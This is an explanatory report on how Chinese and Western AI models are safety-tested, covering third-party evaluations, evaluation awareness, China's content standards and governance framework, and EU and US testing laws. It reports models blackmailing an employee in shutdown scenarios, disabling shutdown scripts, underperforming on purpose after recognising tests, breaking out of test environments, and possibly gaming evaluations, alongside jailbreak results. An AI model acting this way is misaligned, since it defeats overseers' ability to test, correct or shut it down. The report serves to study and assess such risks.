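They also found that the model did better than earlier DeepSeek V4 systems in scenarios involving blackmail and access to dangerous tools, and when its instructions explicitly allowed a shutdown. According to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, the model's performance approached or matched that of leading closed models in several areas.

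#### Why testing began before the release

Fangcun tested the model through DeepSeek's public API between 4 and 25 October and had no private access. DeepSeek released the model on 17 October, so the testing appears to have started 13 days before Fangcun could have used it.

The tests before 17 October were most likely of the September version of V4.1 Flash, or of the older V4 models that Fangcun used for comparison. According to vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a guide for people who run the model on their own hardware, the launch version dates from 9 September, and the "1017" in the name refers to an update with the same architecture and new weights. V4.1 Flash had therefore been out for more than three weeks when Fangcun started.

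If Fangcun tested the update only after its release, it did all the tests in nine days. If some of the published figures come from the September version, they describe a noticeably different model. DeepSeek reports that the update raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of agent work, from 31.2 to 42.3, and a change in ability of that size could easily come with a change in behaviour.

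Any tester who uses an API runs the risk that the host will replace the model in the middle of a study. Testers can avoid this by downloading the weights, which are available for both versions of V4.1 Flash. But the files take up about 511 gigabytes, and running them takes something like a server with eight high-end graphics processors, which many small groups don't have.

Switching between DeepSeek's API and the downloaded version can also change a test unintentionally. V4.1 Flash has a setting, from 1 to 100, for how much it reasons before answering. According to vLLM, "high" means 75 on the API and 50 in the downloaded version. Two teams that both report testing the model at high effort could therefore have given it quite different amounts of reasoning.

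### Six models under one protocol

In *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL* (January 2026), Ma, Wang and colleagues tried to compare models fairly by giving every model of the same type the same tests. The language models came from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and xAI, and the two image generators were Google's Nano Banana Pro and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5. Most of the researchers work at Fudan University, and others at the Shanghai Innovation Institute, Deakin University in Australia and the University of Illinois.

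The text tests had four parts. The benchmark part used five public sets of harmful or biased prompts. The adversarial part used known jailbreaks and was "black-box", meaning the attackers could see only the model's answers. The third part repeated the exercise in 18 languages, and the fourth measured "compliance". Scores are percentages, with higher scores indicating safer results.

| Model | Benchmarks | Jailbreaks | 18 languages | Compliance |
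|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91.59 | 54.26 | 77.50 | 90.22 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.06 | 41.17 | 67.00 | 73.54 |
| Qwen3-VL | 80.19 | 33.42 | 64.00 | 77.11 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 66.60 | 46.39 | 45.97 | 45.97 |

GPT-5.2 came first in everything, but the ranking below it doesn't follow nationality. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL beat Gemini on compliance and on both tests with image inputs, though by less than a point on one of them. On the benchmarks, Qwen3-VL was 11 points behind GPT-5.2, while the American model Grok was 25 points behind. Someone choosing among these models would learn more from knowing the developer than from knowing the country. Among the image generators, the American model did better on every measure, with a 34-point lead under attack, but one model from each country is too few for a national comparison.

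The jailbreak column makes all four models look safer than they would be against a persistent attacker. It gives an overall score for a set of attacks, whereas a real attacker would find one that works and keep using it. In the worst cases, Ma and colleagues saw the safety rate fall below 6%. CAISI avoided this problem when it tested GLM-5.2 by picking the most effective attack for each model.

#### What "compliance" means here

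Ma and colleagues scored the models against a list of risks based on NIST, the European Union's AI Act and FEAT, presumably the fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency principles from Singapore's financial regulator. The scores measure how the models respond to prompts about those risks. They can't show whether a company obeys the law, because many legal duties concern what the company documents and reports, and researchers can't check that by prompting a model. A score of 77% also doesn't mean that Qwen3-VL meets 77% of the requirements.

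None of the three sources is Chinese, so Qwen3-VL's second place can't come simply from training on Chinese content rules. Ma and colleagues think the model follows explicit rules well but fails when someone disguises a request. Qwen3-VL scored 44 points lower under jailbreaks than on compliance, which gives this some support, but GPT-5.2 and Gemini had smaller drops of the same kind, at 36 and 32 points.

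#### Problems with the scoring

The researchers tested Qwen3-VL, from Alibaba, and also used other Qwen models to filter prompts and judge answers. For three of the five benchmarks, they used an open Qwen model to remove easy prompts, then sampled 100 of those left. For all but one benchmark, another Qwen model, Qwen3Guard, judged whether each answer was safe. The filtering probably lowered Qwen3-VL's scores, since it kept the prompts that were hard for a related model. The judging may have raised them, if Qwen3Guard and Qwen3-VL apply similar standards of safety. Nobody can tell from the scores which effect was larger. Adding a second judge from another developer would have been an easy check.

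Samples of 100 are also small. At a safe rate of 85%, each has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way.

Some of the commentary doesn't match the numbers. Ma and colleagues write that Grok ranked "last or near-last across all dimensions", but under jailbreaks it came second and Qwen3-VL came last. Grok's scores for languages and compliance are identical to two decimal places, which may be a coincidence but looks like a copying error. On the tests with images, both Grok and GPT-5.2 scored higher under attack than on the ordinary benchmarks, Grok slightly and GPT-5.2 by five points. Ma and colleagues take this as a sign of shallow safeguards in Grok but call it exceptional robustness in GPT-5.2. A simpler explanation for both results is that the two tests used different prompts and the attacks weren't especially hard.

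None of this threatens the broad result that GPT-5.2 did best. The order of the other three is much less certain.

### When a model recognises the test

Fangcun warned that DeepSeek's model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, as Apollo Research had found with GPT-5.5. Neo Research's founders, Clement Neo and Miro Pluckebaum, tested Chinese models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai to measure this, using a popular set of scenarios from Anthropic. Each scenario puts the model in a fictional situation that threatens its goals or its continued operation. In the best-known one, the model can blackmail an employee who is about to shut it down.

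*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to levels close to those of American models within a few months. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus scored nearly 80%. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports a score of 60% for Kimi K2.6.

The score is presumably the share of runs in which the model's reasoning showed signs of recognition. DeepSeek V4 Pro's reasoning, for example, included a remark that its scenario was probably fictional. This method works best for open-weight models, whose reasoning anyone can read in full. Developers of closed models often show customers only a summary, so the figures for Claude and Kimi may not be based on the same kind of evidence.

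#### What recognition does to a score

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of test runs and recognises the test in 60% of them. If recognition makes no difference to its behaviour, it also misbehaves in 10% of the runs it takes for real. But if it behaves perfectly whenever it recognises the test, all the misbehaviour comes from the other 40% of runs, and the rate among those is 25%. In general, if *m* is the measured rate and *a* is the share of runs in which the model recognises the test, the rate in the remaining runs can be as high as

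*m* / (1 − *a*)

If a model recognizes 80% of tests as tests, as Claude did, a measured misbehavior rate of 10% could mean that it misbehaves 50% of the time when it thinks the situation is real. Tests can also overstate the risk. Astra sometimes went ahead with an attack because it thought its surroundings were fake, and a model that misbehaved only for that reason would be harmless in any situation it thought was real.

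Comparing versions is especially hard because models are getting better at recognizing tests. A new model that blackmails less often than its predecessor may have better values, or it may be better at recognizing the test. Either could explain Fangcun's finding that V4.1 Flash improved on earlier models in such scenarios.

#### Noticing, writing it down and acting on it

A model may recognise a test even if its output doesn't mention it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looked for signs of this in the internal states of six open-weight models, including a Chinese one, Qwen3, with only 8 billion parameters. In all six, a linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal states, could tell test prompts from ordinary ones. Its AUROC was above 0.7 at the best layer of each model, meaning that, given one prompt of each kind, it would rank them correctly more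 than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Earlier Chinese models scored near zero, but they may have registered the difference without mentioning it. However, a probe can also pick up differences in style, such as neater wording in the test prompts, which a model can register without concluding that someone is testing it.

Neo Research attributes the jump to a general rise in capability. That is plausible, since earlier research cited in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* found that larger models are more aware of being evaluated. American models also showed this awareness earlier. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports that Claude 3 Opus remarked in 2024 that it might be in a test, and that Claude Sonnet 3.7 could identify alignment tests and often their exact purpose.

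Newer models may, however, simply recognise Anthropic's scenarios, which are famous and probably described in their training data. A model that recognises the blackmail scenario for this reason wouldn't necessarily recognise a new one.

Recognising a test isn't enough to justify the headlines about "gaming" it, because gaming also means behaving differently as a result. Constantin reports that the models did adjust their behaviour. Neo was more cautious, telling Chow that test results "might not reflect the actual behaviour" of a model in use. To find out whether recognition changes behaviour, a tester would have to run the same scenario with and without it. Outside researchers can try this by steering a model with open weights, but they can't do so with Claude or GPT. Steering means altering the model's internal states during a run to strengthen or weaken the recognition.

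### Money, employers and national loyalties

None of these groups needed a developer's permission to publish, but they can still have other interests. The Kimi K2.5 study has the most obvious conflict of interest. Some of its researchers belonged to a fellows programme run by Anthropic, and the study found Anthropic's model better behaved than a competitor's. Clark, whose newsletter spread the findings, is one of Anthropic's founders. The involvement of university researchers reduces the conflict, and anyone who doubts the results for Kimi can download the model and check them.

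Fangcun says that DeepSeek gave it no money, free computing or special access, but this statement doesn't identify who does fund its work. The company's chief scientist, Dong Yinpeng, told Global Times that safety training isn't enough and that models also need outside monitoring while they run. He sees such monitoring as a direction for Fangcun's products as well as its research, which gives the company some commercial reason to find behaviour that would require it.

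It may also have reasons to go easy on one of China's best-known AI companies. Fangcun's chief executive, Li Xiaojian, was careful to say that the assessment didn't mean his team had found problems specific to DeepSeek. But the published results include clear improvements and embarrassing failures, which is some evidence that neither pressure decided the outcome.

Fangcun's core members come from Tsinghua University, where Dong appears to be an assistant professor, according to the university's *Yinpeng DONG*. This connection has no obvious bearing on a test of DeepSeek, but it would matter more if Fangcun tested Z.ai, which Tsinghua researchers also founded.

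The Fudan report ranks commercial products, so it should have listed an institution for every author, but it lists none for four of them. Any bias toward Chinese models did not put them first, as both did worse than an American model on every measure. Neo Research is based in neither of the countries it compared, but its results depend on a test that one of the American developers wrote.

### What an account can't show

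The four groups could learn far more about the Chinese models than about the American ones. They could read Kimi's full reasoning, retrain the model and keep a fixed copy of it. They had only a customer's access to GPT-5.2 and Claude, so they couldn't tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter.

As a result, outsiders' worst-case findings will mostly concern open-weight models, and the leading open-weight models are Chinese. No independent researcher has published the cost of stripping the refusals from GPT-5.2's weights, because none has the weights. The lack of such a finding is not evidence of how well OpenAI trained its model.

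Outside evaluations also lag behind model releases. The Kimi K2.5 study was circulating by April 2026. Neo Research was reporting on K2.6 in June, and Moonshot released K3 in July. A company that still runs K2.5 can use the study, but it is only a rough guide to K3.

A careful outsider can still separate some causes that are usually mixed together. In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Agarwal (2026) tested K3 both on Moonshot's own service with its filter on and as downloaded weights on another company's servers with no filter. Reporting the filter was an advance, since UK AISI and CAISI hadn't disclosed whether K3's host used one. However, Agarwal also turned the model's reasoning on in the first set-up and off in the second, so either change could explain a difference in results. A third run, with reasoning on and no filter, would have separated the two effects.

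## Testing under Chinese rules

Since August 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has required a security assessment and registration before certain generative AI services open to the public. The requirement, in Article 17 of the regulator's Interim Measures, applies to services with "public opinion or social mobilization capabilities" (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2026). A general chatbot almost certainly qualifies, since it can influence what many people think.

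To pass, a provider must show that its model upholds core socialist values, avoids discrimination, deals fairly in commerce, respects individual rights, and is adequately transparent and reliable. These goals are too broad to measure directly, so a national standard translates them into test questions and pass marks. SESEC, a European office that monitors Chinese standards, describes the 2024 version as a clear standard for the Article 17 assessment. Its successor, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025 and is available in English as *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025).

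Zhang and colleagues call the standard "recommended", so providers have no legal duty to follow it. They are still legally required to pass the assessment, however, and a provider that ignored the standard would need another way to convince the regulator.

### From training data to launch

A provider that follows the standard goes through roughly these steps:

1. It samples every source of training data before collecting from it, and again afterwards. If more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", it can't use the source.
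2. It filters the remaining data and trains the people who label examples for the model. At least one reviewer has to approve every label meant to make the model safer.
3. It builds a library of at least 10,000 keywords, which it updates weekly, and three banks of test questions, which it updates monthly.
4. It tests the model's answers and refusals against the pass marks.
5. It completes the security assessment and registers with the regulator.
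6. After the launch, it monitors what users type, suspends service to people who repeatedly enter illegal material, and repeats its in-house assessment after every important update.

The questions have to cover 31 risks in five groups.

| Group | Number of risks | Examples | Minimum questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subverting state power, separatism, terrorism, pornography | 50 |
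| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, beliefs, gender, age | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, revealing trade secrets | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, breach of privacy | 20 |
| Failure to meet the needs of sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers in medicine or finance | 20 |

The list of 31 risks does not explicitly include hacking or help with biological weapons. The test covers the content of the model's answers, whereas CAISI's ExploitBench runs measured a model's capabilities.

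| Test | Minimum size of bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated content | 2,000 questions | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks, in both checks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The standard sets the number of questions and the topics, but the provider writes the questions, so these pass marks may be less strict than they look. A score of 96% at one company could reflect easier questions than a score of 91% at another.

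The 10% allowance also applies to all the risks combined. A provider could include 50 questions on separatism in a bank of 2,000, and a model that failed every one of them would lose only about 2.5 percentage points. The test method also doesn't require any jailbreaks. A model that complies with almost any malicious request under a jailbreak, as DeepSeek's R1-0528 did in CAISI's tests, could still pass.

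The content test applies to the model's raw output, before any filter has changed it. A developer therefore can't meet the 90% mark with an app filter alone and has to train the model to give acceptable answers. The effects of that training stay in the weights, which fits CAISI's finding that DeepSeek's models repeated Party narratives even without the company's app.

### One refusal judged by two governments

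Suppose a user asks a model in Chinese whether soldiers killed protesters in Beijing in June 1989, a subject that Chinese authorities censor. The model replies that it can't discuss this, and adds that the government's handling of the events kept the country stable.

If the provider has put this question in the bank of questions to refuse, the reply counts as correct and helps the model reach 95%. CAISI counted how often answers to its questions about Chinese history and politics repeated inaccurate or misleading Party narratives. Its graders would probably count the sentence about stability as such a narrative, and an American reader would call the refusal censorship.

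A refusal with no further comment would also pass the Chinese test. Because it repeats no Party narrative, it would count against the model in CAISI's test only if the graders treated the refusal as following the Party line.

A plain account of the killings would reverse the results, because CAISI would find no Party narrative in it and the Chinese provider would record a failure to refuse. The answer might also fail the content test, since one of the 31 risks includes harming the "national image".

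The two governments agree about much else, and both would want a model to refuse to help with a terrorist attack. A model can also fail the Chinese test by refusing too much. The bank of questions that a model is expected to answer must include at least 20 on each of several topics, such as China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs", so a model that avoided Chinese history altogether would probably fail. Developers have to train a model to tell permitted questions from forbidden ones and to answer the permitted ones acceptably. This may be one reason why Chinese models often repeat the official account instead of refusing.

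A low score on CAISI's political questions can therefore mean that a developer followed its own country's rules carefully. The score is still useful to a foreign buyer who wants accurate answers about China, but it is poor evidence that the developer neglected safety.

### Who runs the tests and who sees the results

Providers mostly test their own services. The 2024 version of *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, from China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, is for providers carrying out safety assessments. It also serves as a reference for the government department that judges the safety of those services. The 2025 version adds outside testing institutions as possible users.

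The regulator can see the test results, but providers don't have to share them with users. Providers do have to tell users about the service's purpose and limitations, the models and algorithms behind it, and the personal data they collect. The public can also see which services have registered. In mid-2025, *Abandoned?*, an issue of political scientist Jeff Ding's newsletter ChinAI, pointed to an analysis by Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium that covered 3,739 generative AI tools in China's algorithm registry.

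The standard lists expected results for each part of the assessment, and if the provider misses any required one, that part is "non-compliant". The standard sets no penalty for failing. But since Article 17 makes passing a condition of release, a provider that fails presumably has to fix the model and try again before it can launch.

The Chinese regulator can thus keep a service off the market, a power that CAISI and UK AISI lack under their voluntary agreements. It uses that power mainly to control content. A model that answered questions about Chinese politics perfectly could pass every test in the tables above even if it was also very good at breaking into company networks.

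### Do the rules apply to released weights?

Chinese companies are known abroad for models that anyone can download. Under the wording of the national standard, uploading the weights probably doesn't trigger these duties by itself. The standard defines a generative AI service as one that provides content "to the public", and a provider as someone who offers such a service through "interactive interfaces, programmable interfaces, etc." A chatbot and an API clearly fit these definitions, but a file of weights on Hugging Face produces no content until someone runs it.

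The word "etc." leaves some room for doubt, and the legal duty comes from the Interim Measures, which the regulator could interpret more broadly. The Bulgarian news article *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* also reports that regulation has so far mainly covered public online services in China, but the article isn't a legal analysis and cites no specific rule.

Developers such as DeepSeek also offer their own chat services, so they must undergo the assessment in China. Anyone else who builds a public chatbot in China on downloaded weights becomes a provider and has the same duties. The standard also covers models that run on a user's own device, which must check their output against keyword lists and receive regular updates.

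A company in Germany that downloads the same weights benefits from whatever safety training the developer did for the Chinese market. But it can't assume that a Chinese regulator has approved that version.

### CAICT's voluntary assessments

CAICT, a state research institute, runs a separate programme with an industry association, the AI Industry Alliance (AIIA). The programme's first results were published in April 2024. When Ding checked three Chinese safety benchmarks a year later, only CAICT's was still updated regularly, about once a quarter. The other two dated from 2023 and had changed little since early 2024.

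In July 2025, CAICT published results for 15 models from three companies. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, nine were Qwen models from Alibaba, four were GLM models from Zhipu (now Z.ai) and two were from DeepSeek. CAICT rated one model as controllable risk, three as low risk, nine as medium risk and two as high risk.

These tests covered models that write code. Zhang and colleagues report that one of CAICT's concerns was how often people without professional skills could get complete attack code from a model. This is much closer to the concerns of CAISI and UK AISI than anything in the national standard.

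However, CAICT anonymised most of the results. DeepSeek had two models in the round and two models were rated high-risk, but the published totals don't show whether either was DeepSeek's. A company choosing a coding model can learn that 11 of the 15 had a medium or high risk, but not which ones.

CAICT's November 2025 report describes an unnamed Chinese reasoning model whose rate of harmful output rose by 200% under attack. The rate therefore tripled, but that could be a rise from 1% to 3% or from 20% to 60%.

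CAICT did name DeepSeek's R1 in a joint test with the financial technology company Ant Group. The test found that 6% of the model's reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories, which CAICT called a "new type of content security risk". R1 could therefore refuse the question about 1989 and still worry a Chinese tester because of what it wrote in its chain of thought. The report also covers a flaw that Peking University researchers had found in R1, which could reason endlessly when given the phrase "The distance between two paths in a tree".

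In early 2026 CAICT invited companies to register for a new round of tests in June and July, to be followed by certificates and published results. The announced tests covered coding models, development platforms, AI smartphones, agents used for automated security testing, and how much coding an AI system can do on its own. Companies have a reason to take part because they can show the certificates to customers. But a company that expects a bad result doesn't have to register, so the models that enter may be safer than average.

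The industry ministry started a benchmark of its own that July. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that a research centre under the ministry was recruiting companies and experts to help build it. The benchmark will cover content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness, using automated stress tests and human reviewers.

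The project will include 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in the national standard. The centre helped draft that standard, so the match is probably not a coincidence. If the list is the same, the project could fix a weakness by giving all companies the same questions, but it would leave hacking and biological weapons as thinly covered as they are now.

### The governance framework of September 2026

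Chinese officials take those dangers seriously but address them mostly in guidance. The main document is the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which TC260 released on 14 September. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls TC260 China's most influential AI standards body. The committee prepared the text under the guidance of the cyberspace regulator, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). It had issued earlier versions in 2024 and 2025.

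The framework sorts risks into those inside the technology, those that arise from its use, and wider effects on society. Agents and robots now have their own entries. TC260 describes models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, models that performed worse on purpose after recognising a test, and models that broke out of a test environment and into real systems to improve their scores. It warns that such behaviour makes safety evaluations less reliable. A month later, Fangcun saw DeepSeek V4.1 Flash disable shutdown software too.

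TC260 criticises both closed and open models. Outsiders struggle to audit a closed model's safeguards, while users can remove an open model's safeguards, and the developer can't fix every copy. TC260 also lists foreign export controls on chips and software as a safety risk. This is harder to justify as a technical judgement, and it plainly serves China's position in its trade dispute with the United States.

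OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary, highlights the new framework's five-level risk scale and its appendix on managing agents much as a company manages staff. Each agent gets an identity and as few permissions as possible, needs a person's approval for dangerous operations, and loses its credentials when it is retired. The commentary concludes that Americans fear AI escaping human control, while China fears it escaping the order of state and society. That conclusion fits the content standard well but understates the scope of the new framework, which addresses both fears.

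Zhang and colleagues describe the framework's earlier versions as non-binding, and the new one continues the series. Stricter rules for agents may follow. In May 2026 the cyberspace regulator, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy that requires developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour by agents. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a safety research group in Beijing and Singapore, says it would be the world's first.

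### What the laboratories have promised

Seventeen Chinese companies, among them Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments through the AIIA in December 2024. They promised to assess models before release and to red-team them throughout their life cycle. An updated version in July 2025 also covered the misuse of AI in "frontier fields", and five more companies signed it.

In the same month, the non-profit Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the most detailed Chinese proposal on extreme risks. It uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" as limits for hacking, biological threats and loss of control. A model that approaches a yellow line needs stronger protection and more oversight, and one that crosses a red line may face restrictions on further development or release. The laboratory offers the proposal as an example for other developers, who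 don't have to adopt it.

In December 2026, DeepSeek published a policy for its own models. As ITHome's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* summarises it, there are three levels:

- **Level 1:** the model is weaker than the best open-weight model. DeepSeek may offer it as a service and release the weights.
- **Level 2:** it matches or beats the best open-weight model but not the world's best. DeepSeek must check it against red lines, reduce the risks and approve the release explicitly. Before publishing the weights, it must also test the model without guardrails.
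- **Level 3:** it matches or beats the world's best. DeepSeek must keep the weights private unless it can show a sufficient safety margin and record this internally.

Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) explains that DeepSeek will set a separate level for hacking, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Approval for the app or API doesn't cover the weights, which is sensible because the company's filters don't come with the weights.

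The weakness is that the levels depend on what competitors have released. If Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is still the best open-weight model at hacking, a slightly worse DeepSeek model counts as Level 1 in that area, even though NIST put GLM-5.3 only about four months behind the leading American systems. Each new open release by a competitor also raises the threshold for Level 2, so DeepSeek could treat the same model as risky in January and as routine in March. DeepSeek also judges its own safety margin, against red lines that it says are based mainly on expert judgement.

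The documents differ a good deal in legal force.

| Document | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures on generative AI | August 2023 | Binding on public-facing services |
| National standard GB/T 45654-2025 | In effect since November 2025 | Recommended, supports the binding assessment |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | September 2026 | Guidance |
| National standard on agent safety | In drafting | Mandatory once adopted |
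| AIIA commitments | December 2024, updated July 2025 | Voluntary |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory framework | July 2025 | Voluntary |
| DeepSeek's risk policy | December 2026 | The company's own rules |

China's binding AI rules mostly concern content, while the most dangerous capabilities appear mainly in documents that companies can legally ignore.

### Reporting to the state instead of the public

Zhang Linghan, a law professor who appears to have helped draft the national standard, said in an interview summarised by Ding in ChinAI that Chinese rules for frontier AI don't require regular red-teaming. She said they depend mainly on researchers' ethics and "timely reporting to the government". Anthropic has proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, but China has not.

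There is a reasonable case for keeping test results confidential. A regulator that receives a bad result can stop a launch, which the public can't do. Confidential reports keep details of working attacks away from attackers. Companies may also volunteer more models for testing if their failures stay anonymous, and Ding credits the AIIA's involvement with bringing companies into CAICT's programme.

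Supporters of open models add that anyone can examine the weights. Fangcun's chief executive, Li Xiaojian, told Global Times that outsiders have more opportunities to scrutinize such models than closed ones. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account of the Chinese state broadcaster, argues in HK01's *全球下載量破百億 中國AI大模型開源力破西方偏見* that wide use also helps people find and fix faults. But the same article relays proposals for testing dangerous capabilities before release and reporting major incidents afterwards, which suggests that even defenders of openness don't consider it sufficient on its own.

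Critics object that outsiders can't tell whether a developer tested a model secretly or not at all. When DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* noted that the system card mentioned no pre-release safety evaluations. DeepSeek might have run some and kept them private, the article said, "but we have no way to know". Zhang and colleagues cite a report that the company has tested its models for hacking and self-replication without publishing the results. This makes secret testing more plausible, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek tested V3.2.

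CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University that translates Chinese standards, also doubts that companies racing to release models will follow the standards closely. It finds that the standards committee often publishes its texts late. For example, the government issued GB/T 45654-2025 on 25 April 2025, but the standard appeared on the committee's website only on 30 June.

This secrecy is no longer unique to China, since CAISI had also stopped publishing its research by November 2026. Chinese providers must by law be assessed before they launch, while American developers go to CAISI voluntarily. But the Chinese requirement is of limited help to foreign users. The regulator answers to the Chinese government and checks services offered in China, and a user abroad who downloads a model can't ask the regulator for the results.

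Zhang and colleagues recommend that Chinese regulators keep the assessments but require them to include tests for catastrophic risks. They also want regulators to make frontier developers decide in advance what they will do if a model crosses a dangerous threshold. They argue that this would fit China's existing emergency system, which starts with prevention and monitoring. One of them, Geng Hong of Fudan University, seems to have helped draft the national standard that sets the current tests.

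## What European and American laws make developers test and report

Under European and American laws, the developer of a general-purpose model tests it or hires someone else to, reports some of the results, and risks a fine for failing to do so. None of these laws makes the developer wait for a regulator's approval before release, whereas a Chinese provider has to pass a security assessment before it opens a chatbot to the public.

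The main European law is the EU's AI Act. Its duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. In the United States, the duties come from state laws. California passed SB 53 in September 2025. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, phases in its main duties in 2027 and 2028. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is a useful comparison.

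| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | South Korea AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | As in California | As in California | Systems from 10²⁶ operations that meet further conditions |
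| What must be tested | The model, including by red-teaming, and its systemic risks | Whatever the developer's own published framework sets out | As in California | As in California | Risks over the system's life cycle |
| Who must test | The developer, plus outsiders in most cases under the Code of Practice | The developer | The developer | The developer, with a yearly outside audit of compliance from 2028 | The developer |
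| What the regulator gets | Serious incidents, documents on request, and full risk reports under the Code | Incidents within 15 days, summaries of risks from internal use | Incidents within 72 hours, summaries of risks from internal use, a statement of ownership | As in New York, plus the redacted audit report | Results of the risk work |
| What the public gets | A summary of training data, and summaries of risk reports where needed under the Code | The framework and a report on each new model | As in California | As in California, plus the redacted audit report | No test results |
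| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in New York | 30 million won (about $20,000) |

### Which models count

The laws identify the most powerful models mainly by the amount of computation used to train them. A common rule of thumb puts that at six operations per parameter per token of training text. If a model uses 100 billion parameters for each token and its developer trains it on 40 trillion tokens, the estimate is

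6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (40 × 10¹²) = 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations

That is more than twice the European threshold but about a quarter of the American one. EU law would require the developer to evaluate this model, but the three state laws would require nothing.

The European threshold is also more flexible. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and a developer can argue that a model above it poses none. The American thresholds are fixed, although California's technology department must recommend each year whether to update the state's definitions. The state laws count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by dividing the training into stages.

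In all three states, a company counts as a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Smaller developers of frontier models still have to report incidents and publish basic facts about each model, such as its release date and intended uses, but the penalty clauses cover only large developers. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could therefore train an enormous model and fail to report an incident without facing the fine.

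### The AI Act and its Code of Practice

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (the Act's term for red-teaming). Developers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its infrastructure against attack.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives the details of the tests, which the article doesn't list. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains that the Code is a way to demonstrate compliance with the law and doesn't replace it.

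The Safety and Security chapter requires every signatory with a systemic-risk model to examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; hacking; and harmful manipulation. The developer first writes a framework defining the levels of risk it will accept. For each model, it then runs evaluations, compares the results with those levels and decides whether to go ahead. By the time of release, it normally sends a Model Report with its reasoning and results to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

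Signatories must also bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process or the developer has searched and found nobody qualified. The second exception may matter because few outside groups can test for biological or hacking risks at this level.

Article 55 of the AI Act doesn't specify who must do the testing, and the Act's preamble mentions "internal or independent external testing". The duty to use outsiders comes from the Code, so a developer that hasn't signed it could argue that tests by its own staff are enough. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, went further than the Act's text in November 2026, when she told reporters that using outside experts to test very capable models is an obligation under the Act, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*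 (2026).

#### Who signed

The Commission published its first list of signatories in August 2025. American developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM had signed the whole Code, as had France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. No Chinese developer was on the list.

Meta refused to sign the Code. ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching* quotes the company's complaint that the Code goes "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Meta has a point about outside testing, which the Act doesn't clearly require. But Meta must still comply with Article 55 and convince the AI Office of its compliance in some other way. The Commission has warned that companies in this position may receive more requests for information.

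### The state laws and the developer's own framework

SB 53 doesn't list required tests either, and no state code supplies such a list. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it "approaches" ten matters, including how it recognises dangerous capabilities, protects unreleased weights and manages the risks of using its own models internally. The developer must also follow its framework, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

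One of the ten matters is the use of third parties to assess risks, and a developer could apparently meet this requirement by writing that it uses none. Its report on each new model must summarise its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, but it may lawfully say that none did. A system card that contains this information counts as the report, so developers that already publish detailed cards have little extra to do.

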